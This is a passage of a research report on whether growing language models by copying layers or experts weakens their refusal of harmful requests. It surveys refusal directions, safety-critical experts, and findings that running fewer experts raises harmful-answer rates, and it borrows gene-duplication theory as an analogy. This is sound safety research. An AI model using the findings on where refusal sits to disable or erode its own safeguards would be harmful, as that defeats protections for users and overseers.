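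To see how much those differences mattered, Huang and colleagues wrote each expert as the original weights plus a difference, W_i = W_base + Δ_i. They deleted a random 90% of the entries in Δ_i and multiplied the rest by ten to compensate. Accuracy on a visual question-answering benchmark fell only from 77.5 to 77.4.

A coding model was more sensitive to deletion. When the team deleted 90% of the differences in all its copied blocks, its score on a programming benchmark fell from 64.6 to 58.5. At 99% it fell to zero, possibly because the procedure multiplies the surviving entries by 100, which makes the total change to the weights about ten times as large as the original difference. The zero score therefore doesn't show that the deleted 99% held the model's coding ability.

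Huang and colleagues looked at copies after fine-tuning, whereas Liang and colleagues looked at copies after a long stretch of pre-training. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the similarities of 0.999 and 0.383, although one figure is for experts and the other is for layers.

How long the original trained before copying may matter as well. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trained dense models on D_1 tokens, copied their feed-forward blocks into experts, and continued for D_2 tokens. The final loss followed

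L = A · D_1^(−α_1) · D_2^(−α_2 + α_3·log D_1) + E,

where A, E and the α's are positive constants. A larger D_1 gives the grown model a better start but also makes its loss fall more slowly as D_2 increases. The effect is gradual, since α_3 is only about 0.0008 in the fit across model sizes, compared with 0.085 for α_2.

Liew and colleagues suggest that the copied weights of a heavily trained model are already close to their best values, which makes it harder for the experts to diversify. This is their intuition; they didn't measure how similar the experts were. The two-neuron derivation above is consistent with it, because small differences stop growing once the original has little left to learn. If this is right, copies of a heavily trained released model should stay more similar than copies made partway through pre-training.

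### Forcing the copies apart

Nakamura and colleagues deal with slow specialization by erasing part of each copy. They randomly select a fraction r of the neurons in each expert and replace their weights with random numbers that have the same mean and spread as the originals. Smaller values of r did well early in training, but r = 0.5 later overtook them and was the best value tested. At r = 0.5, each expert keeps half of the original neurons, and any two experts have about a quarter of the originals in common.

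After 500 billion tokens, the eight-expert model averaged 40.3 across 12 benchmarks with this method, 39.1 with added noise and 37.4 with plain copying. Its experts also specialized, with some handling mainly Japanese, English or code.

Dwivedi and colleagues tried a similar method when copying existing experts and found the opposite, that loss rose as they erased more. The two findings are compatible because the setups differed. Nakamura and colleagues trained for much longer and had to separate eight identical experts using an untrained router, whereas Dwivedi and colleagues started with a trained router and experts that already differed.

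Erasing half of every expert would be drastic for a safety-trained model because it changes the model's outputs immediately. The earlier reason to doubt that training on general text would restore refusal also applies here, though none of these experiments tested it.

In *SPRI*, Shan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to get diverse experts without disturbing the original model. They added experts to a small speech-recognition model and trained it to translate English speech into 15 languages. They kept one intact copy of each original block to process every token and added eight routed experts alongside it. They split the block's last weight matrix into mathematically independent components, gave each pair of routed experts a different set, and shrank each set to a thousandth of the original matrix's size.

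Shan and colleagues compared this with three other ways of initializing the routed experts. In the table, KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities are from the original's. Diversity, measured before training, is one minus the average cosine similarity between the experts' last weight matrices. BLEU is a standard score for translation quality.

| Routed experts start as | KL divergence | Diversity | BLEU |
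|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copies | 1.64 | 0.01% | 17.19 |
| Copies with noise | 1.64 | 2% | 18.36 |
| Partly erased copies | 4.93 | 99.99% | 18.85 |
| Small independent components (SPRI) | 0.12 | 88.02% | 22.24 |

Fine-tuning the original dense model gave a BLEU score of 19.66, better than every method except SPRI. The team concludes that a grown model needs both diverse experts and outputs close to the original's, at least when training data are limited.

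The comparison puts plain copying at a greater disadvantage than it appears to. All four versions include the intact copy that processes every token, so adding routed copies whose weights sum to one gives FFN(x) + FFN(x), twice the original output. This expansion changes the model's function, which probably accounts for much of the 1.64. The partly erased copies also seem to have had more erased than Nakamura and colleagues recommend, since erasing half of each expert should give a diversity of about 75%.

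Another of the team's tests weakens the case for preservation. When the team removed the intact copy from SPRI, the model lost most of what kept it close to the original, yet BLEU stayed at 22.24. Training on translations could apparently make up for the loss, but would be much less likely to restore refusal.

### What weight similarity can show about behaviour

Very similar weights can still produce different behaviour. If a weight matrix W has 2,500 input directions and responds about equally to all of them, its response to an input of length one is about ‖W‖/√2,500, or 0.02·‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the matrix's overall size. A copy with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to W can differ from it by 0.045·‖W‖. If all of that difference is in one input direction, the response to that direction changes by 0.045·‖W‖, more than twice the original response. If refusal depends on a few directions, two experts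 could have a cosine similarity of 0.999 and still treat harmful requests quite differently.

Conversely, reordering the neurons in a feed-forward block, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, can bring the cosine similarity close to zero without changing the block's output. Cosine similarity also ignores size. SPRI's routed experts start with a diversity of 88%, but they are so small that they hardly affect the output.

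Two copies can also change in the same way, so their similarity doesn't show that either has kept the original's behaviour. Huang and colleagues tested a design in which all the experts share one trainable block and each adds its own small adjustment. Freezing the shared block lowered the coding model's average score from 61.0 to 59.7, so some of the useful learning was common to every expert. Refusal could likewise fade in every copy while the copies remained nearly identical.

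Swapping copies tests more directly what they do. Liang and colleagues replaced one layer's contribution with another's, rescaled it to the same size, and measured the rise in loss. Swapping feed-forward blocks between layers copied from the same original layer raised the loss by 0.055, compared with 0.098 for layers with different origins. For attention blocks, the figures were 0.029 and 0.099. The related layers could still partly replace each other, even though their weights had moved far apart. Repeating the swaps in a grown safety-trained model, and measuring the refusal gap instead of loss, would show whether its copies are still interchangeable when the model decides whether to refuse.

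## Where in a model does refusal sit?

Copying part of a model can change refusal directly if that part helps produce it, and otherwise only through that part's output. Expert upcycling, for instance, leaves the attention blocks unchanged, so it would be less of a risk to refusal if refusal depended mostly on attention. The evidence on where refusal sits comes from studies of finished models, none of them designed to examine growth, so most of what it implies for copying is inference.

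### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared models' internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds. When a model accepted a harmful instruction, its state at the end of the instruction resembled its states for harmful instructions it refused. Its state at the end of the prompt resembled its states for harmless instructions it accepted. So the earlier state mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, and the later one whether the model would refuse.

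Zhao and colleagues also tested this causally. They added a question to each instruction asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Shifting the model's state on a harmless instruction towards harmfulness changed the answer to "Certainly", while shifting it towards refusal generally left the answer at "No". In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1, according to the team's slides.

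In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most alike around layer 12 and least alike in layers 20 to 28. They also found that the model could register harm while writing an answer even if it had not while processing the prompt. When they trained the model to link the two directions more tightly, attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often on average.

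Harm recognition and refusal also seem to arise at different stages of training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked OLMo-3-7B using checkpoints published from throughout its training. The model's representation of moral content was almost complete by the end of pre-training, and post-training rotated it once without rebuilding it. The base model had only a weak version of the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to the final one. A causal test on the same model suggested that refusal depends on a narrow signal of harm, not on the broader moral content that the model uses to judge right and wrong.

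If grown models behave similarly, continued pre-training on general text might preserve their ability to recognize harm while weakening their refusals. Zhao and colleagues found something like this in a model that had not been grown. After they retrained it to accept harmful instructions, its internal signal of harm was largely unchanged. Measuring both the harm and refusal signals after growth would therefore be useful, because a model that still recognizes harm may need only its refusals retrained.

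### One direction or several?

To find a refusal direction, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through a model, record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other:

r = average on harmful prompts − average on harmless prompts.

If the averages were (2, 5) and (2, 1), r would be (0, 4), and a prompt's second coordinate would show how far it leaned towards refusal. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding such a direction makes models refuse harmless requests and removing it suppresses refusal, which suggested that a single direction controls refusal. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this result.

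Later papers found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in all the models it tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. Pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular.

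Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. The directions produced different styles of refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information. So the 2024 result describes fairly well how to make a model refuse more, but it doesn't fully explain how models represent refusal.

Joad and colleagues also found that pushing harder along any of these directions made the model refuse both harmful and harmless prompts. Duplicating a layer can roughly double its contribution to the residual stream. If that contribution includes a push towards refusal, the deeper model may refuse more often but have a smaller refusal gap.

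The refusal direction may be fairly durable. Chhabra and colleagues studied models that had lost some of their refusals through fine-tuning on specialist data. In a medical version of Llama-2-7B, they strengthened the original model's refusal direction at the layer where the fine-tuned model's own direction was clearest, and the success rate of an automated attack fell from 31% to 4%. Strengthening the fine-tuned model's own direction at that layer lowered it only to 25%. The fine-tuned model could evidently still respond to the original direction. Whether this is also true after growth is unknown, but copying layers or experts at least leaves the coordinates of the residual stream in place.

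### Which layers matter?

Researchers usually find the layer for refusal by computing a candidate direction at every layer and keeping the one with the strongest effect on refusal. Joad and colleagues chose layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 14 in Qwen-7B. In Llama-3-8B, they chose layer 16 for adding the direction but layer 12 for removing it. Chhabra and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change which layer is best.

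Chua and colleagues scored layers by how clearly they separate harmfulness from refusal in the prompt and the answer. They trained the highest-scoring layers, which were layers 25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 21 to 24 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) traced refusal to individual output channels of the feed-forward blocks. The most important channels were mainly in the early and late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the paper selected the top 20% of channels for each of five categories of harmful request. On average, two categories shared about 73% of their selected channels, compared with 20% by chance. Refusals on different subjects therefore seem to use many of the same channels.

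These results don't show how many layers are safety-critical, because the first method returns one layer by design, Chua and colleagues capped the number at four, and *C-ΔΘ* fixed a percentage of channels. The methods also measure different things. Everything a layer adds stays in the residual stream, so the layer where a direction is easiest to detect may be well above the layers that produced it.

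The findings conflict on which layers a developer could copy with the least effect on refusal. If the feed-forward blocks in the early and late layers produce refusal, as *C-ΔΘ* suggests, copying middle layers should disturb it least. But if the model turns harm recognition into refusal in the middle layers, copying those could be the riskiest choice. Only an experiment with repeated layers can show which layers are safer to copy.

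### How concentrated is safety among experts?

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, ran 500 safety-related prompts and 500 general ones through two mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and counted how often the router selected each expert. The general prompts used a broad range of experts, while the safety prompts used a much narrower set.

An expert can be active on safety prompts without contributing to refusal, so the team also tested the effect of disabling experts. In most settings, safety scores fell more when they disabled the five or ten experts most active on safety prompts than when they disabled the same number at random. This is better evidence than the counts alone that refusal is concentrated in a few experts. But on a harder set of prompts, even disabling experts at random substantially lowered Qwen's score.

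MESA tries to spread safety over more experts by choosing carefully which ones to train. Sun and colleagues argue that the experts most active on safety prompts have little left to learn about safety. Rarely used experts have more room to learn, but training them damages the model's other abilities and requires large changes to the router. The team therefore ranks experts by how often the model uses them, from f = 0 for the busiest to f = 100 for the least used, and gives each a cost of

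C(f) = 1 / ((f + α)(100 − f)²).

They set α to 20 for DeepSeek and 10 for Qwen, so the cost is lowest at about f = 20 and f = 27 respectively. Training therefore favours experts that are used often, but not the most heavily used ones. They then balance this cost against the existing pattern of use to select 15% of DeepSeek's experts and 10% of Qwen's. They train these experts on safety examples, and train the router to send safety prompts to them without changing how it handles general prompts.

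The table compares MESA with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model on the same 30,000 examples, half of them about safety. WildJailbreak and Strata contain disguised harmful requests, and their scores are the percentage of responses that a separate model classified as safe. GSM8K tests arithmetic and HumanEval tests programming.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | Strata | GSM8K | HumanEval |
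|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | None added | 43.4 | 70.5 | 56.0 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7 | 92.0 | 16.2 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | MESA | 90.9 | 95.0 | 66.1 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None added | 75.3 | 88.0 | 96.7 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.0 | 88.5 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MESA | 97.7 | 99.0 | 96.4 | 94.5 |

MESA's advantage is clear on DeepSeek, but on Qwen the score on a second programming benchmark fell from 75.6 to 69.4 and the score on a set of hard science questions fell from 54.0 to 49.5. A standard reinforcement learning method also did nearly as well on Qwen, scoring 94.4 on WildJailbreak and 96.4 on GSM8K. None of the team's benchmarks measures how often the models refuse harmless requests, so the scores don't show whether the refusal gap widened.

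When the team trained only DeepSeek's router and left every expert unchanged, the model's WildJailbreak score rose from 43.4 to 60.2. So a model's safety can depend partly on which experts it uses. This matters for growth because expert upcycling can change that selection as soon as the copies are in place.

### Refusal experts or topic experts?

*MESA* builds on *SAFEx* (2025), which argues that a few experts are responsible for much of a model's refusal. *SAFEx* reports that disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in a Qwen3 model lowered the refusal rate by 22%. It also distinguishes experts that detect harmful content from experts that control the response, much as Zhao and colleagues distinguish harmfulness from refusal. But it assigns experts to these groups by how often they are active on plain and disguised harmful requests. This rule doesn't exclude experts that are equally active on harmless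 requests, and *SAFEx* found similar patterns of activity on harmless and plainly harmful requests.

The rival view is that the router chooses experts mainly by the topic of a request, and that those experts also help to refuse. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, gave three mixture-of-experts models the same harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer. The routing for the refusal and the compliant answer was more alike than the routing for refusals of two different requests. They also compared the routing for ordinary coding and translation requests with the routing for versions designed to make the model refuse. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of routing probabilities are identical, was only 0.035 for coding and 0.010 for translation. It was much larger between coding and translation requests.

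Harmfulness had some effect on routing in their experiments. Routing differed by 0.10 between harmful and harmless requests matched for topic and structure, compared with about 0.23 for random pairs. Some experts may therefore respond to harm, even if refusing doesn't require a separate route. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, likewise found that most of Mixtral's experts handled both kinds of prompt, but the study used only 10 prompts of each kind, so it adds little evidence.

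*MESA* also gives some support to the topic view. Harmful requests written like programming tasks shared more experts with ordinary programming than plain harmful requests did.

Similar routing doesn't prove that the topic's experts enforce refusal, because attention or the parts that process every token could do it instead. It also doesn't rule out a few influential experts, since a small change in routing could still have a large effect. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) conclude that refusal is spread unevenly across experts, layers and the rest of the network, and that routing counts were an unreliable guide to it in two of the three models they studied. On present evidence, it seems most likely that some experts matter much more than others but that none handles refusal alone.

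The two views lead to different predictions about growth. If a few experts carry refusal, damage to them should weaken it on many topics at once, and a developer who copies only some of the experts needs to know which ones matter. If each topic's experts carry part of it, every copied expert brings some refusal with it, and any loss of refusal should vary by topic. For example, a grown model that then trains heavily on code might become worse at refusing requests for malicious code while still refusing dangerous medical requests. Measuring the refusal gap separately for each topic would help tell the two views apart, provided the ungrown twin gets the same tests.

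### What doubling the experts does to refusal

An experiment on running models with fewer experts gives a more direct answer about the moment of copying. When a developer doubles the experts in a top-8 model and keeps K at 8, only the four highest-scoring originals and their copies run. With softmax routing, each version gets half of the original's weight p_i, so the output is

Σ (p_i/2 + p_i/2)·E_i(x) = Σ p_i·E_i(x), summed over the top four experts.

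This is exactly what the original model computes if it runs only four experts per token. The same is true in every layer, and for any even K, so a freshly doubled model behaves just like the original with K cut in half. (The small random changes that Dwivedi and colleagues make to the router's biases would make the match approximate.)

Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, tested models with fewer active experts (a lower K) because operators sometimes reduce the number to save time. They used 472 harmful requests, with added text telling the model not to refuse. With about two-thirds of the usual experts, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 46.6% to 65.0% in Qwen1.5-MoE, by 9.5 percentage points in OLMoE, and by 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by less than two points, so that test would have given little sign of the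 rise in harmful answers.

The increase in OLMoE reached 36 points with half of the experts. OLMoE has top-8 routing and softmax weights, so by the arithmetic above, doubling its experts with K fixed would produce the same increase before any further training. The team measured the increase with fewer experts, but the result for copied experts is derived in this report.

The effect varies widely between models. At the two-thirds setting, only three of the nine models became significantly more likely to give harmful answers, and two became safer. OLMoE's refusal may also be easy to damage, since Marbut and colleagues found its safety training weaker than that of the other two models they tested. Still, the result shows that keeping K fixed can seriously damage refusal at the moment of copying.

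Most of the damage arose while the model processed the prompt and produced its first few tokens. Potraghloo and colleagues therefore ran all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. In the three affected models, this brought the change in harmful answers to between −2.1 and +1.3 points. The early damage fits the finding that the model's state just before it answers reflects whether it will refuse. However, Reblitz-Richardson found that in GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before answering, the reasoning could still reverse the decision.

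The same remedy should work for freshly doubled experts. Until training resumes, doubling K for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer makes the enlarged model match the original exactly on those tokens. The developer can then return K to its undoubled value for the rest of the answer to save compute.

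## What does the theory of duplicated genes predict?

Once training resumes, two copies of an expert can take on different work, and refusal could end up in both of them, in one or in neither. Evolutionary biologists have studied a similar problem for more than fifty years. Genomes often gain a second copy of a gene. That copy may then be lost, both may stay as they are, the two may divide the original's work, or one may take on a new function. Duplication-fate theory is meant to explain which of these happens. It suggests predictions that experiments on grown models could test, though it isn't itself evidence about neural networks.

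### Why most duplicates die

A gene has a coding region, which specifies a protein, and often several regulatory regions, which control where and when the body makes that protein. A mutation in the coding region can disable the gene everywhere, while a mutation in a regulatory region may switch it off in only one tissue.

The geneticist Susumu Ohno made the classic argument about duplicated genes in a 1970 book. An essential gene can't change much, because organisms in which it fails don't survive. If the gene is duplicated, one copy can do the essential job while the other accumulates mutations that would previously have been fatal. Occasionally those mutations give the second copy a useful new function, and natural selection then preserves both copies. Biologists now call this neofunctionalization. Hahn (2009), in *Distinguishing Among Evolutionary Models for the Maintenance of Gene Duplicates*,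 points out that Ohno also described two other ways for both copies to last. They could divide the original gene's work, or the organism could benefit from having more of the same protein.

After a gene is duplicated, the spare copy will usually lose its function before it gains a new one, because far more mutations break a gene than improve it. *Preservation of Duplicate Genes by Complementary, Degenerative Mutations* (Force, Lynch and colleagues, 1999) gives the chance that one copy has failed after t generations as about 1 − e^(−2ut), where u is the rate of disabling mutations per copy. If u is one in a million, the chance is 63% after 500,000 generations and 98% after two million.

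Many duplicates have lasted much longer than that. Force and colleagues cite estimates that a clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, has kept about half of its duplicated genes for 30 million years, and that maize has kept 72% for 11 million. Hahn gives a lower figure, 10–30%, for whole-genome duplications in general. Even that range is hard to explain if only a rare beneficial mutation can preserve the second copy.

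### How damage can preserve both copies

Force and colleagues proposed that harmful mutations can preserve a duplicate gene. Many genes do several jobs, each controlled by its own regulatory region. In their duplication-degeneration-complementation model, if each copy loses a different region, the organism needs both copies to do everything the original did. This outcome, called subfunctionalization, requires no beneficial mutation.

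Zebrafish provide a likely example. In mice and chickens, the gene *En1* is active both in the bud that becomes the front limb and in certain neurons of the hindbrain and spinal cord. Zebrafish have two copies, one active in the fin bud and the other in the neurons, as if each had lost one of the original gene's two roles. Force and colleagues say this fits their model, but that proving it would require finding the regulatory regions responsible.

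The chance of this outcome is easy to calculate for a gene with two regulatory regions, A and B. Suppose mutations disable each regulatory region at rate r and each coding region at rate c, and the organism needs A and B each to work in at least one copy of the gene.

1. The first mutation has to hit a regulatory region, because a hit to a coding region disables that copy altogether. The two copies have four regulatory regions and two coding regions between them, so the chance is 4r/(4r + 2c), or 2r/(2r + c).
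2. Say that copy 1 has lost A. Copy 2 must now keep A, so natural selection removes any organism in which copy 2 loses A or its coding region. Three changes can still spread: copy 2 loses B (rate r), copy 1 loses B (rate r), or copy 1 loses its coding region (rate c). Only the loss of B from copy 2 divides the work, so the chance is r/(2r + c).

Multiplying the two gives

P = 2r/(2r + c) × r/(2r + c) = 2r²/(2r + c)².

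If the two rates are equal, P is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, or about 22%. Durrett and Popovic (2009), in *Degenerate Diffusions Arising from Gene Duplication Models*, get the same formula and result. They add that a coding region may easily be 30 times as large as a regulatory region, and therefore 30 times as likely to be hit by a mutation, which reduces P to 2/32², or 1/512. P rises with the number of regulatory regions. Force and colleagues calculate that it is about 30% with five regulatory regions, each failing at 30% of the coding region's rate.

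The formula also assumes a fairly small population. Durrett and Popovic proved that, in a simplified version of the model, the chance of subfunctionalization falls exponentially as the population grows, as Ward and Durrett (2004) had found in simulations. They conclude that subfunctionalization in a large population needs either beneficial mutations or periods when the population was smaller.

Natural selection is essential to this model. It never favours dividing the gene's jobs, but it removes every organism that has lost one of them entirely. Without selection, copy 2 could lose A as well.

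### Dosage, backup and fragility

Duplication also changes how much protein a gene produces, which biologists call its dosage. Extra protein can be beneficial. For example, Hahn describes research showing that human populations with starchy diets have, on average, more copies of the gene for the starch-digesting enzyme in saliva. But some proteins work together in fixed proportions, and copying only one of their genes upsets the balance. Copying the whole genome preserves those proportions, and many of the genes that survive whole-genome duplication are sensitive to dosage. *Learning Retention Mechanisms and Evolutionary Parameters of Duplicate Genes* (DeGiorgio and Assis, 2020) describes dosage balance as an intermediate state that can protect both copies until they acquire different functions.

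An identical copy can also serve as a backup, but selection for backups is weak. A backup helps only when the other copy fails, which is rare, so according to Hahn this selection is only about as strong as the mutation rate. Krakauer and Nowak (1999), in *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes*, also call the preservation of identical copies "problematic".

Once the copies have divided the work, the organism can be more fragile than it was before duplication. In the two-region model, single mutations remove a function at a total rate of c + 2r before duplication. Immediately after duplication that rate is zero, because the other copy covers any loss. After the work has divided, each copy has an essential coding region and an essential regulatory region, so the rate is 2c + 2r. If c = r, the three rates are 3r, 0 and 4r. These rates are derived from the model, not measured.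 Comparing them also leaves out that a mutation in a coding region now removes one function instead of both.

In maize, a gene's duplicate can back it up for one job but not for another. Plants without a working copy of the gene *ZAG1* have defects in the early development of the carpel, the part of the flower that holds the seeds, even though they still have its duplicate, *ZMM2*. Later carpel development still happens, and Force and colleagues attribute this to *ZMM2* becoming active at that stage.

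A changed copy might also interfere with an intact one. *Evolution of a New Function by Degenerative Mutation in Cephalochordate Steroid Receptors* points out that the major models of gene duplication assume the proteins from the two copies don't interact. In *Fate of Duplicated Neural Structures*, Seoane (2020) raises the possibility of interference for brain circuits. People whose two hemispheres have similar language circuits are more likely to have language disorders, perhaps because the circuits conflict. This correlation doesn't show that the duplicate circuits cause the disorders.

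### What experiments and genomes show

In *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) gave bacteria a gene for a fluorescent protein. Some bacteria had two working copies, while others had one working copy and one disabled copy. In each of five rounds, the team introduced random mutations and kept only the brightest cells. The first round of mutations eliminated fluorescence in 74% of cells with one working copy but only 59% of cells with two. If each copy fails independently, both should fail in 0.74 × 0.74 of cells, or about 55%, which is close to the observed 59%.

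After one round, 38% of the cells that started with two working copies had an inactive one, and after four rounds 81% did. These populations accumulated more mutations at first, and some helpful combinations appeared sooner. But their fluorescence didn't improve any faster once the team allowed for the extra brightness that a second copy gives from the start. Tomanek (2024), in *Shining a light on Ohno's dilemma*, attributes the result to that dilemma, in which a copy that serves only as a backup has no protection against the mutations that destroy it.

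Mihajlovic and colleagues also selected some populations for both blue and green light, expecting each copy to specialize in one colour. They found no such division, even in cells that still had two working copies. The mutation rate was very high, at about two changes to the protein per gene per round, which probably destroyed copies faster than would happen in nature. The experiment is therefore better evidence that mutation easily destroys spare copies than that copies can't specialize.

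Shimeld, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Whole genome duplication drove cell type evolution in the vertebrate brain*, studied surviving gene copies by comparing gene activity in brain cells from humans, mice, lizards and lampreys. They attributed 78% of the changes in where duplicated genes were active to subfunctionalization and 21% to neofunctionalization. In 66–80% of families with two copies, one copy was dominant across cell types. However, DeGiorgio and Assis cite studies of flies, mammals, honeybees and grasses in which duplicates often survived by gaining new functions, and Hahn found no clear evidence in 2009 that any one outcome was the most common. Biology therefore offers a list of possible fates for duplicated parts, but no reliable frequencies that can be applied to networks.

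### From genes to experts

The theory applies most naturally to a mixture of experts, because copied experts run side by side and a router selects which ones to use for each input.

| Duplicated genes | Copied experts |
|---|---|
| Mutation | Weight update |
| Natural selection | Training loss |
| Expression (where and when a gene is active) | Routing (which tokens an expert processes) |
| Coding region | The expert's own weights |
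| Loss of one regulatory region | The router stops sending one kind of text to a copy |
| Dosage | An expert's share of the block's output |

The difference between sparse upcycling and expert upcycling also has a parallel in gene duplication. DeGiorgio and Assis describe genes that a cell copies through RNA. These copies have the coding sequence but lack the regulatory regions. Copies in sparse upcycling similarly start without trained routing, while copies in expert upcycling inherit it.

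The comparison between copied experts and duplicated genes fails in several places. Mutations are random, whereas a gradient update changes the weights to reduce the loss on the current batch. An expert that processes many tokens should therefore get better at predicting them, and it should rarely die from accumulated damage, the usual fate of a duplicated gene in the classical model. Load balancing makes such deaths even rarer by keeping weak copies in use. The figure of 2/9 doesn't apply either, because nothing in a network corresponds to the fixed rates r and c.

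Refusal is a partial exception. If the training text contains almost no refusals, the updates don't optimize for refusal, so like random mutations they are more likely to damage it than to improve it. But the gene models treat each mutation as independent, while both copies train on similar text and may be damaged in similar ways.

The most important difference for safety is that a fish without working fins leaves no descendants, whereas a model trained on general text can stop refusing with almost no rise in its training loss.

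A small change to the gene model shows how much the filter matters. Suppose that each copy of an expert loses refusal independently at rate r, that either copy is enough to make the model refuse, and that training never penalizes the loss. The chance that the model still refuses after time t is e^(−rt) with one copy and 1 − (1 − e^(−rt))² with two. When rt is 1, these chances are 37% and 60%. When rt is 3, they are 5% and 10%. So even under these favourable assumptions, a second copy only delays the loss of refusal, increasing the average time until the model stops refusing from 1/r to 1.5/r.

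Copied layers fit the theory less well than copied experts. A copied layer reads what its original has just written to the residual stream, so the two interact from the start, and the standard gene models exclude such interaction. The theory's results about population size also have no obvious counterpart in training, because a training run usually updates one model rather than a population.

### Earlier tests of such analogies

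In *Duplication of Modules Facilitates the Evolution of Functional Specialization* (2000), Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues tested the idea on small neural networks that controlled a simulated robot. The robot had to pick up objects and drop them outside an arena. Each motor had one or two modules, each containing an output unit and a selector unit. When a motor had two, the module with the more active selector controlled it, which is close to top-1 routing. Some networks started with two different random modules per motor, while others started with one and could gain an exact copy of it. In each of 1,000 generations, the best 20 of every 100 networks reproduced, with random mutations.

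In all 10 runs with copied modules, the choice of module came to depend significantly on which part of the task the robot was doing. This happened in only 5 of the 10 runs that started with different modules. However, the copied modules did not make the robots perform better.

The team traced one run generation by generation. The network copied its left-wheel module in generation 329. In generation 330, mutations changed one copy's selector, and the robot began to use one copy mostly while carrying an object and the other mostly while searching. The robot's behaviour didn't change, because the two copies still produced identical outputs. In generation 331, a mutation altered one copy's output weights and performance improved. From then on, moving the mutation to the other copy made performance worse.

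Router noise in expert upcycling can likewise separate identical experts before they differ. But Nakamura and colleagues' partly erased experts specialized better than plain copies, which suggests almost the opposite. The robots' scores also depended on both picking objects up and releasing them correctly, so selection protected both skills, whereas general training text doesn't protect refusal in this way.

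*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies population genetics, a different part of evolutionary theory, to successive generations of models. It covers models that train on other models' output or that developers merge by averaging their weights, not models grown by copying their parts. In Gilestro's simplified model, each generation learns from a random sample of the last one's output, and rare knowledge disappears as rare gene variants do in a small population. Adding m real examples per generation preserves about 2m/(2m + 1) of the original diversity, provided they are a small minority of the training data. Ten examples per generation preserve about 95%, however large the rest of the training set is.

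That figure is for diversity overall, and rare items need much more real data. If something appears in one real example in 10,000, a generation that receives 10,000 real examples has only a 63% chance of getting it at least once. Gilestro divided the simulated knowledge into ten topics and found that one topic kept about half of its rare items when it received all the real data, but 7% when the same data was spread evenly across the topics. By analogy, a grown model would need refusals in its later training data to keep refusing, and good general text wouldn't be enough.

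He also trained language models on a new skill in each of six generations, always mixing in 150 examples from earlier skills. The models didn't forget their first skill in the lineages that never merged, or merged only when it helped. This is consistent with the simulation, but every lineage received the old examples, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without them.

Other predictions failed or needed correction. Gilestro expected models to reject more merges when potential partners could contribute less. Models did reject more merges in later generations, but how much the partner could contribute made no detectable difference. His text generators also lost variety more slowly than the simplified model predicted, while his image generator lost it faster. An analogy between evolution and training can therefore describe the general process correctly but still mispredict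 a particular consequence, so each prediction needs to be tested separately.

### When does a second copy act as a backup?

Copying an expert can make refusal more likely, less likely or leave it unchanged, depending on how the model uses the two copies. Suppose that after further training, each copy still supports refusal on some topic with probability 0.8, independently of the other. If the router sends each request to only one copy, the chance of refusal is 0.8, the same as with a single expert. If both copies run and support from either is enough for refusal, the chance is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. If refusal requires support from both, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

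Which of these applies can depend on dosage. Suppose the original expert pushed the model towards refusal with a strength of 10, and the developer doubles both the experts and K, so that each copy contributes 5. Either copy is enough if the model refuses at a total push of 4 or more, but the model needs both if the threshold is 6. A copy that has learned to comply could also push the other way. If it contributes −5, it cancels the intact copy's 5, and the model fails to refuse even at the lower threshold.

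The 0.96 also depends on the copies failing independently, which is doubtful when both train on similar text. If their failures are correlated at 0.5, the chance that both fail rises from 0.04 to 0.12, and the chance of a refusal falls to 0.88. If they always fail together, the second copy provides no backup.

### Predictions for refusal

The following predictions are inferences from the theory and its limits, because neither Calabretta and colleagues nor Gilestro studied refusal or honesty. The predictions also assume that the copied experts contribute to refusal.

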